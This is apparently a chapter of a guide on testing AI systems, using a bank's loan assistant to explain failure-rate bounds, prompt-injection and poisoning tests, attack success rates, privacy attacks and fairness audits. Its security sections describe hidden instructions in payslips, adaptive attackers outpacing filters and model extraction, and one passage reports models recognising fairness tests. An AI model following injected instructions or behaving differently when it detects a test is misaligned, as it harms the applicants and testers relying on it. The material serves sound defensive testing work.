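Suppose loan officers read 300 conversations and find no false terms. The failure rate could still be above zero.

If the assistant states a false term in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is about 5%. A higher failure rate would make a clean run even less likely. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which the chance of a clean run falls to exactly 5%:

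*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

This is close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 clean trials the bound is 0.99%, which supports the statement "below about 1%". The 95% describes how often the method gives a bound at or above the true failure rate. It does not mean that this assistant has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below 1%.

The same arithmetic applies to the check on the EU AI Act judge, where 50 agreements out of 50 are still consistent with a disagreement rate of about 6%. Bounding the rate of false terms at 0.1% would take about 3,000 conversations without one, so ruling out very rare failures this way is impractical.

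Every failure raises the bound:

| Failures found | 95% upper bound after 300 trials | Trials needed to support "below 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 773 |

With three failures in 300 trials, the observed rate is exactly 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be more than twice that.

The bank should choose a row before testing starts. If it plans 300 trials and allows no failures, an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, will fail the test about 26% of the time. If it plans 773 trials and allows three failures, the same assistant will fail less than 1% of the time. The larger test costs more but is less likely to reject a good system. Testers who start with 300 trials and add more only after seeing a failure give a bad system extra chances to pass, so the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

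The calculation also depends on three assumptions. The first is that the cases are independent. Suppose the 300 questions cover 30 loans, with ten questions about each, and a mistake in a loan's document would spoil all ten answers. In the worst case the bank has only 30 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 10%.

The sample must also have the same mix of cases as real use. If a fifth of real questions concern early repayment and the sample includes none, a run with no failures gives no evidence about how the system handles those questions.

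Finally, the judge has to catch the failures. If the officers notice only half of the false terms, finding none in a run of 300 supports only a failure rate below about 2%. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore, with an automated quality gate meant to block faulty versions. The gate flagged none of 100 simulated conversations, which on its own would suggest a failure rate below about 3%, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same conversations.

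In 125 of 220 conversations, the model judge behind the gate wrote a note about a suspected bug. But its scoring form had only three headings: intent, brand voice and personalisation. It filed 113 of the 114 notes about order confirmations and shopping carts under brand voice. The developers had also not connected any of these scores to the gate, which reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. The scheme had no category for the most common defects, so people who looked only at its results would not have known about them.

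### Setting the threshold

The bank can use statistics to work out how many trials a threshold requires, but not to choose the threshold. If applicants have 50,000 conversations a year about repayment, a 1% failure rate means 500 conversations contain a false term. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a false term does, how often loan officers make the same mistake, and what applicants would lose if the bank switched the assistant off. The bank also has to choose the confidence level, and a more cautious bank might use 99% instead of 95%.

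These are value judgements, and the people who make them may not bear the consequences. The loan product manager gains from an early launch, but the system's errors harm applicants. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should debate values openly, because hiding the debate in mathematics shuts out those most affected by a system. The senior responsible owner should therefore set the threshold after hearing from legal advisers and borrowers' representatives, and record the reasons before anyone sees the results.

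A single threshold for all errors may be too crude, because the bank could allow a slightly higher rate of rounding errors than of missing penalty charges. A threshold of 1% sets how much evidence the bank wants before launch. It doesn't permit the bank to mislead 1% of applicants, and the bank still has to correct every false term it finds.

### Verdict and remedy

The verdict should state what the test covered, for example: "Loan officers found no false repayment terms in 300 conversations with version 4 of the assistant, using questions drawn at random from last year's enquiries. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1%." Someone who reads only "passed" will not know whether the result applies to version 5.

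A result can also be inconclusive. Three failures in 300 do not show whether the true rate is above or below 1%. The bank should not launch on that evidence, but it may decide to run a larger test before it rebuilds anything.

The right remedy for a failure depends on its cause. Luo and Gao separate failures in which the agent could have answered properly from those in which the business never supplied the information. If the assistant quotes last year's rate because the document store still contains last year's leaflet, the product team has to replace the leaflet. If the leaflet is right and the model misreads it, engineers could have the software copy the rate from a table instead of letting the model write it. In both cases, testers need new questions for the retest.

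Automatic correction can make a model's answers worse. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers using reports from a judge that could not see the instructions those answers had to follow. The share of instructions the model satisfied fell from 84% to 70%. When they told the model to revise without a report, the share rose to 87%.

### Two attempts to systematise the steps

Working through all eight steps for every claim is slow, and researchers have tried to make the process more routine. *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski, 2025) concentrates on the early steps and proposes combining two existing methods. PerSpecML guides a team through 60 concerns that can arise in machine-learning projects and helps it discover what different people need from a system. AMDiRE provides structured documents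 for recording those needs and the people responsible for them.

The paper's example is a platform that screens job applications. Data scientists, lawyers, regulators and human resources staff raise concerns, and the team turns these concerns into written requirements such as "Each model decision must be accompanied by a plain-language explanation." This requirement is more specific than "explainability", but a tester would still have to decide what counts as plain language, which decisions to sample and how many bad explanations to allow. The paper sets out a vision, and its authors have not yet tried the framework on a real project.

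Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, focus on the later steps. "Posture" is a term from cybersecurity for an organisation's current state of protection, based on continuous checks. In their framework, managers make a claim based on a regulation or policy, break the claim into objectives, list the risks to each objective, and link every risk to tests that return success or failure. They set an expected success rate for each risk according to how much risk the organisation will accept. If the result falls below that rate, the organisation has to fix the problem.

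Their worked case is a fictitious firm with 2,000 staff that introduces Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, together with a custom agent called PolicyHelper. The firm's claim, based on voluntary Australian guidance, is that both systems protect data and resist attack. Seven tests provide the evidence:

| Risk | Tests and success rates | Weighted result | Required | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
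| Leak of sensitive data | Files with sensitivity labels, 78%; rules that stop Copilot summarising sensitive files, 85%; logging of interactions, 95%; controls on outside AI apps, 90% | 85% | 80% | Pass |
| Prompt injection and misuse | Simulated attacks, 70%; protection while running, 80%; access controls, 90% | 77% | 80% | Fail |

The firm then combines the two results into an overall score of 81.8%, above the board's 80% threshold, and reports "Green with Exceptions". The failed risk stays on record, and the firm has to strengthen PolicyHelper's instructions.

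The case shows every step, so a reader can trace the board's report back to a particular test. However, the framework assumes each test is good, and Lupo and colleagues acknowledge that the overall result is only as sound as the evidence behind it. The 70% for simulated attacks comes from ten attempts, three of which succeeded. With so few attempts, the 95% upper bound on the attackers' success rate is about 61%, but the calculation treats 70% as exact.

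The tests also have a problem with construct validity. The first objective is to stop PolicyHelper from showing sensitive files to people who should not see them, but all four tests for that risk check whether protective measures are in place. None involves asking PolicyHelper for a confidential file.

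## Testing security and privacy

In software testing, attacking a system means deliberately trying to make it do something its owner has forbidden. A tester might attack PolicyHelper, for example, by asking it for a confidential file. Testers rely on attacks for both security and privacy because ordinary use rarely shows what a determined person could get out of a system.

Attacking a system can show that it has a weakness, but not that it has none. If a tester persuades the loan assistant to reveal another applicant's income, the weakness exists, however many other attempts failed. If the tester never succeeds, the bank knows only that this tester failed using certain methods for a certain number of hours. The 3/*n* bound that the bank used for false repayment terms helps little here, because it assumes that the test cases resemble the ones the system will receive. That is reasonable for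 applicants' questions, but an attacker will search for a single payslip that gets the assistant to reveal the data and then use it again.

### Four kinds of attack

The main kinds of attack to consider when testing security are prompt injection (planting instructions in text the model reads), poisoning (corrupting the data it learns from), evasion (slightly altering an input to mislead the model) and model extraction (copying the model through repeated queries).

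*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks published by NIST, notes that extraction is often a step towards another attack, since an attacker with a copy of a model can study it at leisure. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* gives the example of a model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. A tester who can't see inside the model trains a substitute on other pictures of horses, uses it to find deceptive pictures, and discovers that some of them also fool the original. The bank therefore shouldn't assume that keeping its ranking model secret protects it from evasion.

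Poisoning is the hardest of the four to test by attack. A poisoned model may behave normally until an input contains a particular trigger, and the tester doesn't know what the trigger is. Testers can try triggers from earlier cases or compare the model with one trained on clean data, but neither method rules out a trigger that nobody has thought of. The real cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe include Tay, a chatbot that learned from its Twitter users in 2016 and that Microsoft took down in less than a day. In each case, the attackers relied on the system continuing to learn after release. The bank's ranking model learns only when the bank retrains it, so staff can inspect new data first.

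### A test from objective to remedy

OWASP AI Exchange describes a test for prompt injection that the bank can apply to the first failure in its table, in which hidden text in a payslip moves an application up the queue. The test checks whether text in a payslip can affect anything beyond the figures the payslip is supposed to supply.

The tester begins with known attacks from public collections and adapts them to the bank. A general collection may include many attempts to make a chatbot use offensive language, which would not help a borrower get a quicker answer. The tester then decides how to detect whether each attack has succeeded. This is easy for payslips, because the tester invents them and knows the correct income. The software can flag any case where the assistant extracts a different figure or the application changes its place in the queue.

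Next, the tester uploads the payslips through the same web page that applicants use. Text sent straight to the language model would bypass the bank's filters, so the result wouldn't apply to the live system. The model version, instructions and permissions also have to match that system. The tester runs each attack several times, because the model's output varies, and tries different wording and formatting in case a filter recognises only the original version. The tester also uploads some honest payslips, because a filter could stop every attack by rejecting all payslips, which would make it useless to the bank.

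The bank judges the results by how serious each successful attack is and how likely someone is to try it. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to assume that attackers already know the attacks. It also gives a system little credit for resisting simple variations, since anyone can get tools that generate more of them. Every applicant can upload a payslip, so the bank might decide beforehand that the system fails if an attack changes the queue even once. It could be more lenient about a misspelt employer's name, which doesn't affect the ranking.

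As a remedy, mastepanoski recommends keeping outside content separate from the system's instructions, cleaning it before the model reads it and limiting what the model can do in response. The bank's engineers could allow only numbers in expected fields to reach the ranking model, and send the file to a loan officer if the income differs from what the applicant declared. A hidden instruction might still mislead the language model, but it would have much less effect on the queue. Merely telling the model to ignore instructions in payslips would be a weak fix, because OWASP AI Exchange warns that injection can override controls that exist only in the model's instructions. It suggests testing the software behind the model directly.

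The tester then repeats the old attacks and adds new ones. The report should give the steps to reproduce each successful attack, how often it worked, and which kinds of attack the tester left out.

### Attack success rate and repetition

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. The goal must be reported with the rate, because the same payslips can produce very different rates depending on whether success means that the model repeated some of the hidden text or that the application moved up the queue.

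A low rate is less reassuring when attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 63%

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker needs about 1,000 attempts to reach the same 63% chance. Staff would probably notice someone who uploaded 1,000 payslips, but a script could send 1,000 chat messages overnight. Limits on attempts are therefore part of the defence, and the bank should test them too.

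Real attempts are often not independent. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, 98% of attacks would have succeeded by the 20th. Most likely, attacks succeeded easily in some test scenarios and almost never in others.

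An average rate doesn't show this kind of difference. A rate of 1% could mean that every trick works once in 100 attempts, or that one trick in 100 works every time. In the second case, anyone who finds the trick can use it at will and share it. Testers should therefore report both the rate per attempt and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, along with the number of attempts.

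### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that defences which pass tests on fixed sets of attacks often fail against attackers who adapt to them. Developers can tune a filter until it blocks every attack on a published list, but a real attacker sees what the filter blocks and tries something else.

The bank should use a published set of attacks as a first check and also hire testers who know how its filters work and have time to revise their attacks. The testers need to try long conversations as well as single messages, since OWASP AI Exchange cautions that a system that resists one message may still fail over many turns.

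How long testers should continue depends on which attackers the bank is worried about. In its evasion test, OWASP AI Exchange has testers search until they have put in as much effort as the relevant attacker would. An applicant might spend an evening trying to jump the queue. A loan broker who submits hundreds of applications a month has far more to gain, so the bank might give its testers several weeks. A report of "no successful attacks" is almost impossible to interpret unless it includes how much effort the testers made.

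### Results for models in 2026

AI developers publish attack results in system cards, the reports that accompany their models. The table below gives some of these results for prompt injection. VentureBeat reported the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and, in a later article, for Opus 4.8. The company blog Digital Applied (2026) reported those for Claude Fable 5, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported those for GPT-5.6 Sol.

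| Model and date | Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Coding, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, by the 200th attempt, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, by the 200th attempt, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | Web browser, per attempt, no safeguards | 31.5% |
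| Claude Opus 4.8, May | Web browser, with safeguards | 0.5% |
| Claude Fable 5, June | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Direct attacks by an automated attacker | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Indirect attacks | 3.77% |

Attack success rates depended heavily on the setting. No attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in the coding test, but most succeeded through a graphical interface. Safeguards reduced the rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%, so the bank needs to know whether its contract includes the safeguards that the developer tested. For GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect attacks succeeded about 75 times as often as direct ones. A payslip with hidden text is an indirect attack, so the 0.05% figure for direct attacks would greatly understate its risk.

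The rates can't be used to rank the models because the developers used different attacks and environments. TechRepublic also notes that OpenAI's percentages are shares of test attempts, not the probability of a breach in service. Comparisons on the same test suggest progress. On the browser test without safeguards, the rate per attempt fell from 50.7% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8. On adaptive attacks in coding, it fell from 2.09% for Opus 4.8 to 0.41% for Fable 5.

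Reports on later models also show improvement. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. In September, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 states that the company had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but its search could have missed one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that in alignment tests "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and the same is true of tests against attacks.

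No developer has tested its model inside the bank's loan assistant, with the bank's filters and payslips. The published rates can help the bank choose a vendor, but it still has to run its own attacks.

### Leaks while the system is in use

Applicants type their incomes and debts into the chat, so the data protection officer starts with the chat. A tester invents two applicants and gives the first an unusual income, such as $83,417. The tester logs in as the second applicant and tries to get the assistant to reveal the figure. Searching the bank's logs and temporary files for "83,417" also shows whether the bank is keeping the figure somewhere it shouldn't.

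The assistant may refuse to reveal the income even though the language model has received it. OWASP AI Exchange therefore recommends testing the document search separately, by using one person's credentials to request another's files. If the search returns the wrong applicant's payslip, the system fails the test, even if the model never mentions it. The document search is conventional software with written access rules, so testers can check it far more thoroughly than they can check whether a language model will withhold information.

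### Memorisation and canaries

Personal data can also leak from a trained model if the model has memorised it, which means retaining details of particular training examples as well as general patterns. Developers can't always prevent memorisation without losing accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that a model has to memorise some of its training data to perform nearly as well as possible on certain tasks.

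Testers can measure memorisation by planting canaries, which are invented and easily recognised examples, in the training data. Suppose the bank wants to train a language model on old letters to customers. A tester makes up 2,000 account numbers and adds a random 1,000 of them to the letters. After training, the tester checks whether the model assigns higher probability to the planted numbers than to the other 1,000. Because the choice was random, a clear difference between the two groups must come from memorisation.

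Canaries are deliberately unusual, and models often memorise unusual examples more readily than ordinary ones. Canary tests therefore give a better idea of the risk to a borrower with a very distinctive history than of the average risk. The tester also has to plant canaries before training, so the bank depends on the vendor's results for the rented language model.

### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to establish whether someone's record was in the training data. Membership can itself be sensitive. GovTech Singapore's *Measuring Privacy Risks* gives the example of a disease registry. If the bank trained a model only on customers who had missed payments, anyone who established that a neighbour's record was in the data would learn that the neighbour had missed payments.

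The attack works because models usually fit the examples they were trained on better than new ones. In the simplest version, the attacker measures the model's error on a record and guesses that the record was in the training data if the error is below a threshold. Another version takes more computation. The attacker trains many imitations of the model, called shadow models, on data the attacker chooses, and uses them to learn how a model responds to records it was trained on. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the two methods have similar precision when the attacker allows few false positives.

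The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack correctly identifies, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. Suppose a tester tries an attack on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members and gets a TPR of 5% and an FPR of 0.1%. The attack labels 510 people as members, and 500 of them are, so 98% of those labels are correct. Yet its overall accuracy is only about 52%, when tossing a coin would give 50%. Reporting only the accuracy would hide a serious leak affecting 500 people.

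Members and non-members also have to be comparable. If the members are borrowers from 2020 and the non-members are borrowers from 2025, an attack may succeed just because interest rates changed between those years. For language models, the Alan Turing Institute's *Membership Inference Attack Testing* suggests several remedies, including splitting the data at random before training and planting random sequences, as in the canary test.

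### Differential privacy

A model that withstands every attack tested might still fail against a better one. Differential privacy, a property of the training procedure, provides a guarantee that covers every attack on a person's training record, including those not yet invented. Developers usually achieve it by limiting how much any one record can influence the model and adding random noise during training.

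The idea is to compare two training runs, one with a certain person's record and one without it. For any set of possible results *S*, a differentially private procedure satisfies

P(result in *S*, with the record) ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> × P(result in *S*, without the record) + δ

The same must hold with the two runs swapped, and for every possible record. Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probabilities, so a smaller value means stronger privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases where this limit fails.

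Now let *S* be all the results that would lead an attacker to guess "member". The probability on the left is then the attacker's true positive rate, and the probability on the right is the false positive rate:

TPR ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> × FPR + δ

If ε is 1, δ is negligible and the attacker accepts a false positive rate of 0.1%, the true positive rate can't exceed about 0.27%. If ε is 4, the limit rises to about 5.5%. Once ε reaches 7, the attacker could in principle identify nearly every member.

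The words "differentially private" therefore mean little without the value of ε. Vassilev and colleagues report that the 2020 US census release used an ε of 19.61. At that value, the formula usefully limits an attack only if its FPR is below about three in a billion. The actual leakage may be much smaller than the guarantee allows, because the analysis assumes the worst case, but the guarantee alone doesn't show this.

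The bank should also check what counts as one "record". If the guarantee applies to each loan and a customer has had three loans, the ε for that customer is three times as large. The guarantee covers only training data, so it doesn't stop the assistant from showing one applicant another's payslip from the document store, and it doesn't prevent model extraction.

### Checking a guarantee by attack

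An attack can test whether a system lives up to its stated ε. Take the attack with a TPR of 5% and an FPR of 0.1%. If δ is negligible, the formula gives

0.05 ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> × 0.001

so *e*<sup>ε</sup> must be at least 50, and ε must be at least ln 50, or about 3.9.

This is a lower bound, since a stronger attack might show that ε is larger. A mathematical proof gives an upper bound. If the developer has proved that ε is at most 8, the two results are compatible, and the true value lies between 3.9 and 8. If the developer claims to have proved that ε is at most 2, the two results contradict each other. The software may contain a bug, or the proof may rest on an assumption that doesn't hold in practice.

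If an attack does no better than guessing, its TPR equals its FPR, and the formula shows only that ε is at least zero. The true value could still be 8, so a failed attack can't replace the proof. Vassilev and colleagues recommend using both, because a proof often overestimates the leakage and an attack can underestimate it.

The lower bound also has a margin of error. An FPR of 0.1% among 10,000 non-members means only ten false positives, and another sample might have produced 15. If the tester treats all the results as independent, the attack shows with 95% confidence only that ε is at least about 3.2, which still contradicts a claimed limit of 2. But results from a single training run may not be independent, and auditors have special methods for that case.

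### Privacy duties that no attack can test

The loan assistant could resist every one of these attacks while the bank was breaking privacy law, for example by training the ranking model on records from customers who had never agreed to that use. The model would give the same answers if they had agreed, so a tester who can only query the model can't detect the violation. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* includes a test for data minimisation and consent, but much of the evidence has to come from the bank's records.

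Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation needs one of six legal bases, such as consent, to process personal data, and must declare which one before it starts. EPIC's *Data Minimization*, a guide from a US privacy group, explains that consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and that clicking "I accept" on a long and confusing policy doesn't count. A database column with a "yes" for every applicant would therefore not be enough, and an inspector would also read the form that applicants saw and check whether they could refuse.

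Checking for data minimisation also requires judgement. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2025) describes data minimisation as a ban on collecting, using or keeping more personal data than an identified, lawful purpose requires. An attack might show that the bank holds applicants' marital status, but someone still has to decide whether the bank needs it to assess a loan.

| Duty | What an attack can show | What an inspector examines |
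|---|---|---|
| Valid consent, where the bank relies on it | Nothing | The form, the date each person agreed, and what happened to people who refused |
| Lawful purpose | Nothing | The purpose recorded before collection, and every later use |
| Data minimisation | That the bank holds a certain item | The reason for collecting each item, and how long the bank keeps it |
| Deletion from all copies | That at least one copy survives | The list of storage places, deletion logs, backup schedules and vendors' confirmations |

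Deletion is the one duty in the table that testers can partly check for themselves. They can create an invented applicant with an unusual income, ask the bank to delete the file, and then search for the income figure. OWASP AI Exchange recommends confirming that a deleted document has also disappeared from the search index and from temporary copies. Finding the figure proves that deletion failed, but a search that doesn't find it may have missed a copy in an old backup or a spreadsheet on someone's laptop. The inspector's main task is to check whether the bank's list of copies is complete, by following the data from the upload page to every system and company that receives it.

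A trained model can also retain traces of a deleted record. The bank can retrain the ranking model without that record, which is expensive but reliable, or use an approximate method that adjusts the existing model to reduce the record's influence. Membership inference may reveal that an approximate method has failed, but it can't prove that it has worked. If the bank retrains, an inspector can compare the list of deleted records with the new model's training data to confirm that none remain.

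## Testing fairness, harmful output and explanations

Responsible AI is less settled than security or privacy, because the tester first has to choose what counts as a failure. If a tester gets the loan assistant to reveal another applicant's income, everyone at the bank will agree that the assistant has failed. But the same ranking can meet one definition of fairness and violate another.

### Three definitions of a fair ranking

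Suppose the ranking model flags some applications as likely to end in default, and flagged applications wait three weeks longer for a loan officer. The fair lending manager wants to know whether the model treats two groups of applicants equally. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, sets out several definitions of equal treatment for software that predicts which criminal defendants will reoffend. Three of them carry over to loans:

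- Equal selection rates: the model flags the same share of each group.
- Equal error rates: the model makes both kinds of mistake equally often in each group. It wrongly flags the same share of the people who would repay (the false positive rate, or FPR) and misses the same share of the people who would default (the false negative rate, or FNR).
- Equal predictive value: a flag is right equally often in each group. The share of flagged applicants who would default is the positive predictive value, or PPV.

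A model usually can't have both equal error rates and equal predictive value. To see why, take a group of *N* applicants and let *p* be the share who would default. The model correctly flags *p* × (1 − FNR) × *N* of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*) × *N* applicants who would repay gives Chouldechova's relation:

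FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different default rates, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows 1,000 applicants from each group, with default rates of 50% and 20%. These rates are unrealistically high but keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would default, and flagged | 400 | 160 |
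| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Would repay, but flagged | 100 | 40 |
| PPV | 80% | 80% |
| FNR | 20% | 20% |
| FPR | 20% | 5% |
| Share of group flagged | 50% | 20% |

The model flags reliable applicants in group A four times as often as those in group B. Each flag causes a three-week delay, so reliable applicants wait an average of about four extra days in group A and one in group B.

The bank could try to bring group A's false positive rate down to 5%. If it keeps the PPV at 80%, the FNR in group A rises to 80%, and the model misses 400 of the 500 people who would default. If it could keep the FNR at 20% instead, flags would be correct 94% of the time in group A but only 80% of the time in group B. The conflict disappears only if the groups default at the same rate, or if the model never flags anyone who would repay.

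A tester can measure all of these rates, at least for the applicants the bank lent to, and report that the ranking meets one definition and fails the other two. Testing cannot determine which definition the bank should have used.

### Arguments over the definitions

Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to assess defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was right equally often for both groups. Both claims were correct. Among the 6,150 defendants in Chouldechova's analysis, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score with equal predictive value had to have unequal error rates.

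Equal error rates appeal to people who think about the reliable applicant in group A, who waits longer because of what others in the group do. People who think about the loan officer prefer equal predictive value, because if a flag means a 94% risk for one group and 80% for the other, the officer has a reason to treat the two groups' flags differently. Equal selection rates do not depend on who would repay. To flag half of group B, the model would have to flag at least 300 people who would have repaid. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

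The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves. Hedden imagines people in two rooms, each holding a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. A forecaster who reads the labels treats everyone alike, but will have different error rates in the two rooms if the mix of coins differs. Calibration, which requires a score of 30% to mean a 30% chance in both groups, is the only criterion Hedden considers that the example does not rule out. The analogy's weak point is that a bank cannot read an applicant's true chance of default off a label. The bank has to estimate that chance from past loans, and the chance depends partly on the interest rate the bank charges.

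Ben Green rejects the choice between fairness definitions in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), arguing that they conflict because analysts look at a single decision and treat its circumstances as fixed. The bank could also ask why the groups default at different rates, and why a flag has to cause a delay. If a flag led to a call from a debt adviser instead, the false positive rates would still be 20% and 5%, but a wrong flag would take only ten minutes of a reliable applicant's time.

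Green's argument about what the bank should consider is persuasive, but the fair lending manager still has to test the bank's current ranking. The manager should agree on a definition of fairness with the bank's lawyers before seeing any results, and report the other rates as well.

### Paired tests

Error rates suit the ranking model because the bank can compare its scores with later repayments. For a language model that reads documents and answers questions, testers often use a paired test. They copy an application, change only the name or another sign of group membership, and compare what the system does with each version. Economists developed the method by sending employers fictitious résumés.

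Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, had 14 language models play a hiring manager. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates for about 6,000 real US job postings, answering "yes" or "no" to a phone interview for each candidate. The candidates in a pair had the same education and work history, but one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, said yes only to the candidate with the white name in 953 pairs and only to the one with the Black name in 443. The gap of 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points, is larger than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among large US employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, although they tested only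 one model from the older generation.

*Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) ran a test closer to the bank's business. It gave four small models real mortgage applications and changed only the neighbourhood. Three of the models denied the minority-neighbourhood versions significantly more often. The largest gap was in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications when the neighbourhood was Hispanic and 34.0% when it was white. Mistral-7B showed almost no difference.

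The two studies found opposite biases in Llama-3.1-8B. It had the strongest preference for Black names in the hiring test, but denied mortgage applications from Black neighbourhoods more often in every state examined. The studies differed both in the task and in whether names or neighbourhoods indicated race, so either difference could explain the reversal. The bank can't assume that the group a model favours in a vendor's hiring test is the group it would favour in lending.

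Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests and varied only the names. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. Without that correction, about two in 36 would look significant by chance. They also measured how small an effect they could have detected. For lending, their ranking test would probably have missed a penalty smaller than 0.13 places in a list of four. Because only the names varied, the result does not show how these models respond to neighbourhoods.

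### Running a paired test on the loan assistant

A language model may give different answers to the same application. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a clinical agent that chose a different action in 8.7% of repeated runs. If swapping names changes 6% of the loan assistant's answers, this instability alone may be the cause. The tester therefore has to run some applications twice unchanged and use the share of answers that differ as a baseline. The tester also needs several names per group, since a model may react to one particular name.

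Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons across 24 model configurations in their own tests of pain treatment, and found no difference that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But their first study was too small to rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in decisions to recommend opioids. They describe the opioid results as "no detected difference, not proof of none".

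Vohra and Ravikiran also found that being listed first raised a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an effect about as large as any demographic difference they measured. The bank should rotate the order so that each group appears equally often in each position.

The tester can check the analysis by planting a known bias in the results. When Vohra and Ravikiran planted a penalty of 0.50 places, their analysis recovered 0.48, but it couldn't reliably distinguish a penalty of 0.05 from zero. They also report a mistake in one part of their study, where Black names appeared to lower ratings by 0.32 points on a five-point scale because those names had been on weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the difference was 0.01.

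### From paired tests to real applicants

A paired test predicts how the system treats real applicants only if its inputs resemble theirs. Applicants reveal their background in many ways, and a test usually covers one. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent three models 14.8 million prompts asking for health, salary or legal advice. They signalled the user's race through a name, dialect, earlier conversation or an explicit statement. Each signal shifted the models' answers. The shifts for Black and white users were almost identical when the type of signal was the same, with a correlation of about 0.98, but different types of signal for the same group produced shifts with a correlation of only about 0.66. Names usually produced little or no racial gap, while dialect and explicit statements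 often produced one. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, even the direction of the gap depended on the signal. A bank that tests only names could therefore miss how its assistant treats applicants who write in dialect.

Models can also recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under different names, and the models ranked them equal every time. When asked what the request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also ranked the applications equal when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties may reflect identical content rather than recognition of the test. Either way, the bank would learn nothing from such a test. It should place the altered applications among others of varying quality, as Vohra and Ravikiran did in their main ranking test.

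Realistic detail can change the result of a fairness test. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) made hiring prompts more realistic by adding company names, descriptions of company culture and instructions such as accepting only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, and simple instructions against bias, which earlier studies had found effective, no longer worked.

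Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, tested whether artificial tests predict bias in more realistic tasks. They scored seven models on short puzzles about gender and occupation, such as deciding whom "she" refers to in a sentence about a physician and a secretary. They also had the models write bedtime stories, user profiles and language exercises. Using the puzzle scores to pick the model least biased in these writing tasks worked no better than chance. Seven models is a small sample, and they measured bias in the writing, not its effects on people.

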